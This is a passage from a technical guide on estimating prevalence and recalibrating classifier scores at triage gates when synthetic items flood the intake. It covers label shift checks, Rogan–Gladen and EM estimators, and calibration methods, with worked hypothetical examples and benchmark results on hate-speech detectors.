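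Swearing was probably a major cause. It appeared in 53% of GPT-4's non-hateful texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's, including compliments. Some of it may have come from the jailbreak prompts, which can make a model swear even in harmless text. If so, a popular new prompt could shift a cell as much as a new model does.

Most detectors scored lower on human-written posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube than on text generated by most of the models. An operator therefore can't assume that a detector will make fewer errors on human text than on synthetic text.

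Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. On the original texts, they got almost the same overall results, with an F1 of 0.819 for Perspective against the original 0.821, and they found the same gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also confirmed that detectors did worse on human text.

Some scores for individual models differ quite a bit, such as 0.933 instead of 0.878 for Perspective on GPT-3.5. Much of this seems to be due to a change of measure. The original F1 averages the scores for hateful and non-hateful text, while the reproduced figures match the score for hateful text alone. Perspective's original error rates imply 0.932 on that measure for GPT-3.5 and 0.613 for GPT-4, and Becker and colleagues report 0.933 and 0.613. The scores for the Baichuan2 model fell too far to be explained by the change of measure.

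The reproduction produced different results for newer models. Given the same prompts, the current version of GPT-4 and two later OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, wrote no hateful texts, though the small open model Mistral-Instruct wrote 1,253. Becker and colleagues still conclude that detectors do significantly worse on text from models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. For GPT-5-nano, worse performance can only mean more false alarms, because the model wrote no hate speech for the detectors to miss.

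The labels for the new texts are also less reliable because they came from another language model, GPT-5-mini, which had mislabelled 18% of the original non-hateful texts as hateful. Its F1 on the original set was 0.865, about the same as the best detector's, so any difference between a good detector's output and these labels could be a labelling error.

An operator who moves a threshold between two audits could easily mistake the effect for a shift in the intake. Becker and colleagues chose the threshold with the best overall F1 for each detector. At its new threshold, Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508. The problem disappeared when the researchers went back to the original results.

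### Comparing error rates by cell

The best check uses an audit sample that records each item's origin. Before comparing rates, the operator should have reviewers relabel a few hundred old items under the current rules. If many labels change, the definition of a target has changed, and error rates from the two periods measure different things.

The operator then calculates the share flagged in each of the four cells, using the same threshold as before, and compares each share with those of the other cells and with its own earlier value.

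- If real and synthetic items have the same rates as each other and as in the old validation, label shift is a reasonable assumption at that threshold.
- If the rates differ by origin but each cell matches its old value, the mixture has changed. The operator can calculate the new overall rates from the cell rates and the new shares.
- If a cell no longer matches its own old value, its items have changed, perhaps because of a new generator. The operator has to measure that cell again.

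Real and synthetic non-targets are easy to compare. In version B, a random sample of 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic non-targets would contain about 20 and 50 flagged items respectively, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Targets are much harder to compare. To distinguish a true positive rate of 0.90 from one of 0.80, the operator needs around 200 real and 200 synthetic targets. These must include the targets the classifier missed, in their proper proportion, and the operator would find only about two of those in a random audit of 10,000 unflagged items. A shift in the targets can therefore go unnoticed long after a shift in the non-targets has become obvious.

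The comparison also depends on accurate records of each item's origin. If reviewers or software mistake convincing synthetic items for real ones, the two cells will look more alike than they are. The classifier's performance can also vary within a cell. Perspective's F1 on AI-written text, for example, ranged from 0.667 for texts about gay people to 0.933 for texts about Christians. If the influx of synthetic items changed which groups the texts were about, the cell's overall error rate would change even if the generator stayed the same.

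### Testing whether AUC has moved

AUC measures how well the scores rank targets above non-targets, whatever the prevalence. Under label shift, both classes look as they did before, so AUC stays the same. Tasche (2025) uses this as a necessary condition in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, so a change in AUC rules out label shift.

The test is easy to run on an audit sample, using the sampling weights, and doesn't require the operator to know which items are synthetic. But it isn't very sensitive. If the scores in version B are normal with equal variance, AUC falls only from 0.991 to 0.983 even though the false positive rate more than doubles. With 85 randomly chosen targets, the standard error of AUC would be about 0.006, so the operator could easily mistake the drop for random variation.

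AUC can also stay the same while the gate fails. Suppose a new camera format or compression method lowers every score by one standard deviation. The ranking doesn't change, so neither does AUC, but at the old threshold the hypothetical classifier's true positive rate falls from 0.90 to 0.61, and it misses 3,900 targets a month instead of 1,000. Similarly, in *REALIS* (2026), a test of detectors for AI-made images, one detector had an AUC of 0.81 but caught only 12% of the AI-made images, because it scored nearly all images, real or AI-made, below its threshold. So although a change in AUC is good evidence against label shift, an unchanged AUC is only weak evidence for it.

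Tasche also describes an "implied AUC", which an analyst can calculate without new labels by treating the scores as probabilities. It isn't useful as a check here because the calculation assumes that the scores are still calibrated.

### Comparing score histograms

The last check needs no labels from the new intake. If both classes have kept their old distributions of scores, the new distribution must be a mixture of the two:

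> new share in a score band = prevalence × old share of targets in the band + (1 − prevalence) × old share of non-targets in the band

The operator looks for a single prevalence that fits the scores in every band. No single prevalence does so for version B, again assuming normally distributed scores. The table groups the scores into bands by their distance from the old non-target average, in standard deviations (SD).

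| Score band | Old non-targets | Old targets | Mixture with the same share flagged | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the average | 50.0% | under 0.1% | 48.5% | 37.2% |
| 0 to 1 SD above | 34.1% | 0.9% | 33.2% | 37.3% |
| 1 SD above to the threshold | 13.9% | 9.0% | 13.7% | 20.9% |
| Flagged | 2.0% | 90.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |

Matching the share flagged would require a prevalence of 2.9%, but the true prevalence is 0.2%, and the other bands would still be well off. Matching the lowest band would require about a quarter of all items to be targets, and the classifier would then flag about a quarter of the queue. In version A, where the synthetic items have the same scores as old non-targets, a prevalence of 0.2% fits every band.

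With millions of scores, even a trivial mismatch will be statistically significant, so the operator should consider how large the mismatch is. The old target histogram is usually the least reliable part of the comparison because it comes from few labelled items. A mismatch confined to the highest scores may only mean that the validation set was too small.

More seriously, a class-conditional shift can imitate a change in prevalence perfectly. Suppose 96.6% of the synthetic items in version B score like old non-targets and 3.4% score like old targets. The classifier still flags 5% of them, and precision is still 3.9%. But the new histogram is now an exact mixture of the old ones, with an apparent prevalence of 2.9%. The operator would conclude that the queue contained about 146,000 targets instead of 10,000. Scores alone cannot rule this out, however many there are. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis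 Testing by Betting on Predictions* states formally that a change in unlabelled inputs is evidence of a change in prevalence only if each class still looks the same.

The same ambiguity occurs in real data. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran four safety classifiers on images for training an image generator. Of the synthetic images, 14.7% were flagged by at least one classifier, compared with 6.1% of the real ones. The synthetic collection may have contained more unsafe images, or the classifiers may have raised more false alarms on it. People would have to label a random sample from each collection to find out.

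## Estimating the new base rate from unlabelled scores

Under label shift, the classifier's old error rates still apply, so an operator can use them to estimate the number of targets from the number of alerts without waiting for new labels. If the error rates have changed, the estimate will look just as precise but may be wrong.

### Correcting the alert rate

The alert rate is a poor estimate of prevalence because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed targets. Before the flood, the hypothetical classifier flags 2.9% of items, but only 1% are targets. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, concludes that counting flagged items without a correction can work only if the count was right on the old data and prevalence has barely changed since.

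Rogan and Gladen published the usual correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by splitting the alerts into true and false ones:

> alert rate = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives the correction:

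> prevalence = (alert rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In version A, the classifier flags 108,800 of 5,000,000 items, an alert rate of 0.02176. The formula gives (0.02176 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.002, which is the true prevalence of 0.2%.

In version B the alert rate is 0.04576, and the same formula gives an estimated prevalence of 2.9%. True prevalence has fallen from 1% to 0.2%, but the operator would conclude that it had nearly tripled. The estimate is wrong because the formula still uses a false positive rate of 0.02, and so counts the extra false alarms as targets.

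The error could also go the other way. If the classifier flagged only 1% of the synthetic items, the alert rate would be about 1.4% and the estimated prevalence would be −0.7%. As Edwards and colleagues explain, no prevalence could produce such an alert rate with the assumed error rates. The operator can at least tell from an impossible estimate that something is wrong, whereas 2.9% looks believable.

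### When the false positive rate exceeds prevalence

Even when the label shift assumption holds exactly, the correction works badly if targets are much rarer than false alarms. In version A, it depends on a gap of 0.176 percentage points between the alert rate and the false positive rate. The table shows the estimate when the operator slightly mismeasures one error rate.

| Error rates used | Estimated prevalence in version A |
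|---|---|
| Correct values (0.90 and 0.02) | 0.20% |
| True positive rate of 0.80 | 0.23% |
| False positive rate of 0.018 | 0.43% |
| False positive rate of 0.022 | −0.03% |

An error of a tenth in the false positive rate can more than double the estimated base rate or make it negative, while errors in the true positive rate have little effect.

Edwards and colleagues give an example from a health survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. A separate validation study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly gave a positive result for one of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure remains very uncertain. About 80% of the variance comes from estimating the false positive rate on only 32 people.

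Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, make a related complaint about COVID-19 surveys. They object that the correction often gives negative values and treats the error rates as known, when researchers have estimated them from data. Rogan and Gladen did provide a formula that includes this uncertainty:

> variance = [a(1 − a)/N + p²t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/n₀] / (t − f)²

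*a* is the alert rate among *N* items, and *p* is the estimated prevalence. The true positive rate *t* is estimated from *n₁* labelled targets, and the false positive rate *f* from *n₀* labelled non-targets. The first term is tiny when there are millions of items, and the second is tiny when targets are rare, because it contains *p*². That leaves the last term, which only more labelled non-targets can reduce.

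If the operator of version A measured the false positive rate on 10,000 non-targets, the estimated prevalence would have a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, almost as large as the prevalence itself. An audit that labels 1,000 flagged and 10,000 unflagged items from the current intake would have a standard error of about 0.024 points. The audit is nearly seven times as precise for a similar number of labels, and it doesn't assume label shift. With the correction, though, the operator can reuse the same validation labels every month for as long as the error rates stay the same.

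The correction works much better when the false positive rate is well below prevalence. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* begins with a classifier that normally finds pneumonia in 0.1% of chest X-rays and then suddenly finds it in 5%. Since it used to flag only 0.1% of X-rays, its false positive rate can't be much higher than that. Under label shift, nearly all the new positives must be real. If the classifier catches 70% of cases, about 7% of patients have pneumonia, and any plausible error in the false positive rate barely changes that figure.

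### More than two classes

Some gates sort items into several classes. A software project might want to know how many reports describe vulnerabilities, how many describe ordinary bugs and how many describe neither. The operator can tabulate the classifier's past decisions in a confusion matrix, where each column shows how the classifier labelled items from one true class.

| Classifier's decision | True vulnerability | True ordinary bug | Neither |
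|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary bug | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Suppose the classifier now labels 14% of reports as vulnerabilities, 31.5% as ordinary bugs and 54.5% as neither. Each row gives one equation, such as 0.14 = 0.80 × vulnerabilities + 0.10 × bugs + 0.05 × neither. The only shares that satisfy all three equations are 10%, 30% and 60%. In matrix notation,

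> decision shares = C × class shares, so class shares = C⁻¹ × decision shares

With two classes, this is the Rogan–Gladen formula. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* uses a version that estimates the ratio of each class's new share to its old one. This version assumes label shift, old examples of every class, and an invertible confusion matrix. The matrix can't be inverted if the classifier can't tell two classes apart. The classifier may be biased, inaccurate or uncalibrated as long as its errors stay the same.

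The paper also proves an upper limit on the squared error of these ratios. Even for a perfect classifier, the limit is proportional to one over the square of the rarest class's old share. That factor is 10,000 when the share is 1% and 4 when there are two equally common classes. The limit is a worst case, but it is another reason to be cautious about changes in a rare class.

Estimates can also fall below 0% or above 100%. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, say this is common in practice. In their example, a classifier is right 80% of the time on each of two classes and assigns every item in a new sample to the first. Inverting the matrix gives shares of 133% and −33%. Sipka and colleagues instead search only among valid shares for the ones that make the observed decisions most likely, which here gives 100% and 0%. This keeps the estimate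 within range but doesn't correct errors in the inputs. With this method, a false positive rate measured as 0.022 in version A would lead to an estimate of zero targets, when there are 10,000.

In 2019, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues proposed a regularised form of the method that penalises ratios far from 1. The penalty keeps the estimate close to the old prevalence unless there is strong evidence of a change. This makes wild estimates from small samples less likely, but it also makes the method slower to detect a real change, such as the fivefold fall in version A.

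### Using the scores themselves

A confusion matrix counts an item just above the threshold the same as one with the highest possible score. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker described a method that uses each item's score. It applies expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting a model when some of the data are hidden, in this case the labels.

EM starts from the old prevalence and alternates between two steps. The first adjusts each score to the current estimate of prevalence, using Bayes' rule:

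> adjusted score = r₁ × score / [r₁ × score + r₀ × (1 − score)]

Here r₁ is the current estimate divided by the old prevalence, and r₀ is the same ratio for non-targets. The second step averages the adjusted scores:

> new estimate of prevalence = sum of adjusted scores / number of items

Suppose the old prevalence was 50% and five new items arrive with the scores in the first column.

| Original score | Adjusted in round 1 (prevalence 50%) | Adjusted in round 2 (prevalence 40%) |
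|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.857 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.143 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.143 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.069 |
| Average | 0.400 | 0.342 |

Round 1 leaves the scores alone because the estimate still equals the old prevalence. Their average is 40%, so round 2 lowers every score, and the new average is 34%. A third round gives 31%, and the estimate eventually settles at about 26%, where adjusting the scores no longer changes their average. (Five items are far too few for a real estimate.)

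*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) proves that the likelihood EM maximises is concave, so EM can't get stuck at a suboptimal estimate. Each EM iteration takes time proportional to the number of items, so even a queue of five million is manageable.

### Why EM needs calibrated scores

EM treats a score of 0.9 as a 90% probability that an item is a target. If the classifier is overconfident, EM gives that item too much weight. EM therefore needs calibrated scores, although the confusion-matrix method does not.

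*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) works out the effect for a classifier that gives every item one of two scores. Suppose the classifier is right 80% of the time on both classes but scores items as if it were right 90% of the time, and prevalence was 50% when the operator validated it. If prevalence falls to 30%, EM estimates 35%, and if it falls to 10%, EM estimates 20%. The error is proportional to both the miscalibration and the size of the shift, so a check made while prevalence was stable would not reveal the problem.

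Garg and colleagues also prove that EM converges to the correct base rate under label shift if the scores are calibrated and the confusion matrix is invertible. With more than two classes, the class probabilities must be calibrated jointly, so checking each class separately is not enough.

### What the comparisons found

Alexandari and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and retinal scans from people with diabetes. They changed the mix of classes in the test sets and measured the squared error of the estimated ratios. Here are their results on CIFAR-10 for the most extreme shifts, with 8,000 validation images and 8,000 test images.

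| Calibration | EM | Confusion matrix, using scores | Regularised confusion matrix, using scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00795 | 0.00092 | 0.00090 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.00091 | 0.00090 |
| Temperature scaling with bias correction | 0.00022 | 0.00104 | 0.00093 |

Without calibration, EM had almost nine times the error of the plain confusion-matrix method. Temperature scaling, which raises or lowers the confidence of all scores by the same factor, barely helped. When Alexandari and colleagues added an offset for each class, EM's error fell to about a fifth of the confusion-matrix method's. EM usually did best on the other datasets too, although the regularised method was slightly better for mild shifts on CIFAR-100 with the largest samples.

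Garg and colleagues attribute EM's advantage to the detail in the scores, which a confusion matrix discards. When they gave EM only the information in a confusion matrix, the two methods performed about equally well. With finer calibration, EM's squared error was two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift.

These experiments don't closely resemble a triage queue, because they mostly used ten or more classes and their error measure averages over all of them. In the test most like a search for rare targets, Alexandari and colleagues reduced one of the ten digits to 1% of the sample. With 8,000 images and bias correction, EM and the confusion-matrix method had nearly equal errors (0.00052 and 0.00055).

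EM also gets version B wrong. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, as in earlier examples, EM estimates a prevalence of 1.1%. That is closer to the true 0.2% than the Rogan–Gladen estimate of 2.9%, but it may do more harm, because the old prevalence was 1% and the operator would conclude that little had changed.

Under label shift, both methods should give the same answer apart from sampling error and miscalibration, as they do in version A. A gap as large as the one between 1.1% and 2.9% is therefore a reason to distrust both estimates. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because both would be equally wrong if some of the synthetic items scored exactly like old targets.

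### Updating the estimate one item at a time

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) introduces LEIP, which replaces EM's repeated averaging with a running count. LEIP first accepts the classifier's most confident decisions and counts how many fall into each class. It then goes through the remaining items from most to least confident. It adjusts each item's scores to the class shares counted so far, assigns the item to its most probable class and adds it to the count. Finally, it adjusts every item's scores to the final shares and counts again.

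LEIP needs a weaker kind of calibration than EM because LEIP uses only the class with the highest predicted probability. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the most extreme shifts on CIFAR-10, with bias-corrected temperature scaling and 2,500 validation images, LEIP's squared error was 0.0021, compared with 0.0032 for EM and 0.0047 for the regularised confusion matrix. Without calibration, the regularised confusion matrix had the lowest error, at 0.0053, compared with 0.0126 for LEIP and 0.0141 for EM.

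LEIP's improvement over EM is convincing only when the calibration is good. Zhang and colleagues write that LEIP consistently outperforms EM, but on MNIST with plain temperature scaling it did slightly worse in all nine of the conditions they report.

Counting top classes also works poorly for rare targets. Suppose that in version A the method already had the right prevalence and perfectly adjusted scores. Only about 42% of targets would then have a probability above 0.5, as would around 1,000 non-targets. The method would count about 5,300 targets instead of 10,000. EM avoids this bias by adding up probabilities, so ten items with a probability of 0.1 count as one target.

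### How the methods perform under other shifts

Most comparisons create label shift by removing random members of a class from the test set. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) tested other kinds of shift. They trained classifiers on 5,000 Amazon reviews of books and electronics, then estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. The six methods included a plain count, a simple average of the scores, the Rogan–Gladen correction and EM.

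EM did best overall under label shift. When the share of positive reviews differed by 50 percentage points between training and test data, its average error was 2 to 3 points, compared with about 17 for the plain count and 9 for the Rogan–Gladen correction.

González and colleagues then kept the share of positive reviews at 50% and changed the mix of products. When the mix stayed the same, EM's average error was 1.5 percentage points. When they trained on electronics alone and tested on books alone, the error rose to 20 points, the worst of the six methods. The plain count was off by 10.7 points and the simple average by 6.5. The change in vocabulary had shifted EM's estimate of prevalence, although prevalence itself had not changed.

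When the product mix changed moderately and the share of positive reviews rose from 50% to 75%, EM's error was about 3 points and the simple average's was about 11, so we can't conclude that a simple average is safer. A method that makes no adjustment does well when prevalence hasn't changed, but the operator doesn't need a new estimate in that case.

In another experiment, closer to a synthetic flood, González and colleagues varied the number of positive book reviews and kept the other three groups unchanged, so prevalence and the make-up of the positive class changed together. The methods that correct for label shift got worse. The plain count and the simple average improved slightly, but only because two of their errors happened to offset each other. In a synthetic flood the growing group is usually among the non-targets, but the same difficulty arises because prevalence and the make-up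 of a class still change together.

These error sizes are not reliable forecasts for a triage queue, because the classifier used word counts and positive reviews made up at least 2% of its training data. Even so, the Rogan–Gladen correction gave its most extreme errors when one class made up only 2% of the training reviews. That was about 100 examples, too few to measure the classifier's error rates well.

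Operators often assume instead, without noticing, that precision has not changed. If last year's precision was 31%, they multiply this month's alerts by 0.31 and add an allowance for misses. Tasche points out that this shortcut generally fails even under covariate shift. It also fails under label shift. In version A it would give about 39,000 targets, nearly four times the true number.

### A new class or a few changing features

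If the operator can label synthetic non-targets as a class of their own, a changing mixture becomes ordinary label shift with three classes. González and colleagues make the same point about hidden subgroups in general. With three classes, the operator needs old examples of each and at least three possible outputs, such as score bands, because one flag can't separate them.

When a new image generator appears, there are no old examples of its output. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) addresses this problem, assuming that the old classes look the same as before, that their shares may change in any way, and that one new class may appear. The problem has no unique answer without a further assumption, because the new class might look exactly like a mixture of the old ones.

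The usual way out is to find a region of the data where only one old class occurs. In any score band,

> prevalence of an old class ≤ share of new items in the band / share of that class in the band

because other classes can only add items to the band. If no other class reaches it, the two sides are equal.

The very highest scores are the natural place to look for targets. In version B, about 3,200 items score more than four standard deviations above the old non-target average. About 25% of old targets score that high, so there can be at most around 12,700 targets, or 0.25% of all items. This is much closer to the true 0.2% than the estimates from EM or the Rogan–Gladen correction, because almost none of the synthetic items in this example score that high. If 3.4% of the synthetic items scored like targets, the calculation would again give 2.9%.

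The method also doesn't reveal what the new class contains, so someone has to look at a sample. Some of its members may be synthetic targets that score lower than the old ones, and the limit of 12,700 doesn't cover them.

Sparse joint shift, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou described in 2022, allows prevalence and a few features to change together. It assumes that among items of the same class with the same values of those features, everything else looks as it did before. For an identity checker, the changing features might be the phone model and the country of the document. The operator doesn't have to know in advance which features have changed, because the method searches for a small set that explains the difference between the old and new data.

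Once the features are known, the operator can correct each group separately, but each correction needs error rates measured on that group. Suppose that in version B an item's file format shows whether it is synthetic. The alert rate is 2.88% in the old group and 5% in the synthetic group. Applying the old false positive rate to both gives estimated prevalences of 1% and 3.4%, and the overall estimate is still 2.9%. If the old validation data included enough synthetic non-targets to measure their false positive rate of 0.05, the estimate for the synthetic group would fall to zero and the overall estimate would be correct.

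This can't work for a new generator, because nobody has measured its error rates. Each extra feature also splits the labelled targets into smaller groups, and most operators have few targets.

### Updating the estimate in a stream

A gate that runs continuously can repeat the calculation every day. Daily figures are noisy, so the operator can combine each one with the previous estimate:

> new estimate = (1 − w) × previous estimate + w × today's corrected alert rate

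In version A, about 167,000 items arrive each day, and chance variation in the alerts gives the daily estimate a standard error of 0.04 percentage points. A weight *w* of 0.1 reduces the standard error to about 0.01 points, but the estimate then takes around three weeks to reflect 90% of a lasting change. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate takes four days and has a standard error of 0.02 points.

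Smoothing doesn't remove an error in the measured false positive rate, because that error is the same every day. If the operator measured the rate on 10,000 non-targets, the resulting standard error of 0.16 points remains however long the stream runs. In version B the smoothed estimate would settle towards 2.9%, and an operator could easily mistake its stability for accuracy.

The best weight depends on how quickly prevalence changes, which the operator doesn't know. *Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives algorithms that adapt to the speed of change. They have a guarantee on "dynamic regret", the classifier's total extra loss compared with one that knew the true class shares at every step. Over *T* steps, if the class shares move by a total of *V*, this regret grows at most roughly in proportion to T^(2/3) × V^(1/3). The average extra loss per step therefore approaches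 zero if *V* grows more slowly than *T*.

This guarantee covers the long-run average, so the estimate can still be badly wrong in the week a flood begins. The guarantee also requires label shift at every step and a confusion matrix that stays valid throughout. Zhang and colleagues leave a streaming version of their 2026 method to future work.

### Checking the estimate with a few labelled alerts

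Every estimate of prevalence implies a precision, the share of alerts that should be true, which the operator can check with little effort. This precision is the estimated number of targets times the true positive rate, divided by the number of alerts. The table shows the calculation for version B.

| Calculation | Estimated prevalence | True alerts expected in a random sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|
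| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.9% | 58 |
| EM | 1.1% | 22 |
| Limit from the highest scores | 0.25% | 5 |
| Actual values | 0.2% | 4 |

Labelling 100 randomly chosen alerts would almost certainly rule out the first two estimates. The check works even when synthetic items score exactly like old targets, so it should be routine before anyone changes a threshold or staffing plan because of an estimated change in prevalence.

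A sample of alerts can't reveal a fall in the true positive rate. Suppose that in version A the targets have also changed and the classifier now catches only half of them. The Rogan–Gladen correction would estimate about 5,500 targets instead of 10,000. That estimate implies that 4.7% of alerts are true, and the actual figure would be 4.8%, so the sample would appear consistent with the estimate.

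The operator should discard the estimate and rely on an audit sample if the precision check fails, if different methods clearly disagree, or if the estimate is further below zero than chance would explain. The operator should also do this after any known change that calls for an extra audit, until that audit confirms the old error rates. When prevalence is well below the false positive rate, as in version A, the operator should rely mainly on audits from the start and use the estimate from unlabelled scores mostly as a daily signal that another audit may be due.

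## Recalibrating scores and resetting thresholds

Once an audit has established the new prevalence, the operator can correct the classifier's scores without retraining it. Under label shift, the correction is exact if the scores were calibrated before the shift. The operator can then treat the scores as probabilities again and use them to set the threshold, but the correction does not make the classifier better at distinguishing targets from non-targets.

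### Correcting a score for a new prevalence

Bayes' rule in odds form applies to a single score just as it does to an alert. Under label shift the likelihood ratio for each score stays the same, and only the prior odds (targets per non-target in the queue) change:

> new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

In version A the prior odds fall from 1/99 to 1/499, so the operator applies prior correction by multiplying all odds by 99/499, or about 0.198. A calibrated score of 0.50 means odds of 1 to 1. The corrected odds are 0.198 to 1, which is a probability of 0.198/1.198, or about 0.17.

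Tasche points out that an operator who knows only the new prevalence can transform the scores in many ways so that their average matches it. For example, the operator of version A could multiply every score by about 0.38. This would give the same 0.2% average as prior correction, but very different high scores.

| Original score | Prior correction | Every score × 0.38 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
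| 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

The factor of 0.38 and the other estimates for the hypothetical queue below assume normal scores with equal variance. Prior correction is the right choice only under the label shift assumption. The operator can check that assumption with little effort by averaging the corrected scores over the whole queue, which should give the prevalence used in the correction. In version B the average would be nearly 0.4% instead of 0.2%, because the new items score higher than old non-targets did.

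Prior correction multiplies every item's odds by the same number, so the ranking of items, the ROC curve and the AUC stay the same. If the operator converts the old threshold in the same way, the classifier flags the same items as before.

### Calibrating before correcting

Prior correction treats the old score as a true probability. Suppose that before the flood only 30% of items with a score of 0.50 were targets. Correcting the raw score in version A would then give 0.17, when the right value is about 0.08. The operator therefore has to calibrate the scores first, using labelled items from the old queue. Three calibration methods are common.

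Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by one number, *T*. A *T* above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, which helps if the classifier is overconfident. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75. But a score of 0.01 becomes 0.09, so when targets are rare, the same adjustment can make the low scores that most items receive too high.

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve to the labelled items:

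> log-odds that an item is a target = a × score + b

Here *a* stretches or compresses the scores and *b* shifts them all up or down. The scores should be in log-odds. Developers often discard most non-targets before training, which makes the classifier's probabilities too high. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that Platt scaling cannot properly calibrate even a perfect classifier trained this way. It fails because raw probabilities are entered as the scores. The right correction is a constant shift in log-odds, which *b* can supply exactly if the operator enters log-odds.

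Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It sorts the labelled items by score and merges neighbours wherever the share of targets would otherwise fall as the score rises. If six items in ascending order are non-target, non-target, target, non-target, target and target, the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The method can fit any rising curve, but with few labels it produces unjustified probabilities of 0 and 1. Prior correction can't repair these because it multiplies the odds, and odds of zero or infinity don't change when multiplied.

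Recalibration methods that assume less need more labels. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, calibrated boosted decision trees on eight problems with 32 to 8,192 labelled cases. Platt scaling beat isotonic regression with fewer than about 2,000 cases. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, calibrated a text classifier separately for several groups of questions. Temperature scaling was close to its best with 10 labels per group, while Platt scaling needed about 20 and isotonic regression about 80 to do comparably well. The questions were synthetic, a language model labelled them, and most were not about anything rare.

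*Low-Shot Validation* (2021) found that, contrary to the usual advice, isotonic regression did better than Platt scaling for rare categories with only tens of labels and severe imbalance. That advice is therefore a starting point, and an operator with enough labels should try both methods and compare them on items not used to fit either.

At a triage gate, the number of labelled targets matters more than the total number of labels. A random sample of 2,000 items contains about 20 targets at a prevalence of 1%, and about four at 0.2%. Sampling more heavily from high scores is a good way to find more targets, and it doesn't bias the share of targets at any given score. Picking equal numbers of targets and non-targets does bias that share, because it changes the prevalence that the fitted scores reflect.

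*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of calibration methods, ran nearly 2,000 experiments and found that smooth functions beat methods that sort scores into bins. But only 13 of the experiments involved two-class image classifiers, and the benchmark does not test changes in prevalence.

Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, prove that under label shift the best possible recalibration is the best recalibration for the old data followed by prior correction. They also simulate a fall in prevalence from 50% to 10%, with 1,000 labelled items from before the shift and 100 from after it. The error in the table is the average squared gap between the recalibrated score and the true probability.

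| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Calibrate on the 1,000 old labels | 0.019 |
| Calibrate on the 100 new labels | 0.051 |
| Prior correction only | 0.026 |
| Calibrate on old labels, then correct the prior | 0.0034 |

Calibrating on the new labels alone did worst because 100 labels are too few to learn a whole curve. The combined method uses them only to estimate one number, the new prevalence. According to the theory, cutting the error to a tenth takes about ten times as many new labels with the combined method and about 32 times as many when calibrating from scratch.

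The advantage shrinks when targets are very rare, because even one number is hard to estimate. For a prevalence of 0.2%, the guarantee that Sun and colleagues proved requires more than 68,000 new labels at 90% confidence. That is a worst-case condition, and an audit that samples flagged and unflagged items separately needs far fewer labels.

### Finding out which prevalence the scores already reflect

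The "old" prevalence in the formula is the one built into the scores, which may differ from last year's prevalence in the queue. A classifier trained on equal numbers of targets and non-targets usually produces scores suited to a prevalence of 50%. If the operator then calibrated it on the old queue, the scores reflect a prevalence of 1%. If the operator has since calibrated it again with labels from version A, the scores reflect 0.2% and need no correction for prevalence.

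Correcting scores twice is an easy mistake, especially when a vendor and an operator both adjust them. In version A, one correction lowers an original score of 0.50 to 0.17, and a second lowers it to 0.04. With a threshold of 0.05, the gate would then let through items that have a one-in-six chance of being targets. The operator should store the raw, calibrated and corrected scores separately, along with the prevalence assumed for each.

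Weighting during calibration can also include the prevalence correction. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, calibrate and correct in one step. They fit a curve like Platt's to the old labels but weight each class by its new prevalence divided by its old one. In version A, targets would have a weight of 0.2 and non-targets about 1.01. The resulting scores already reflect the new prevalence, so a separate correction afterwards would adjust for it twice.

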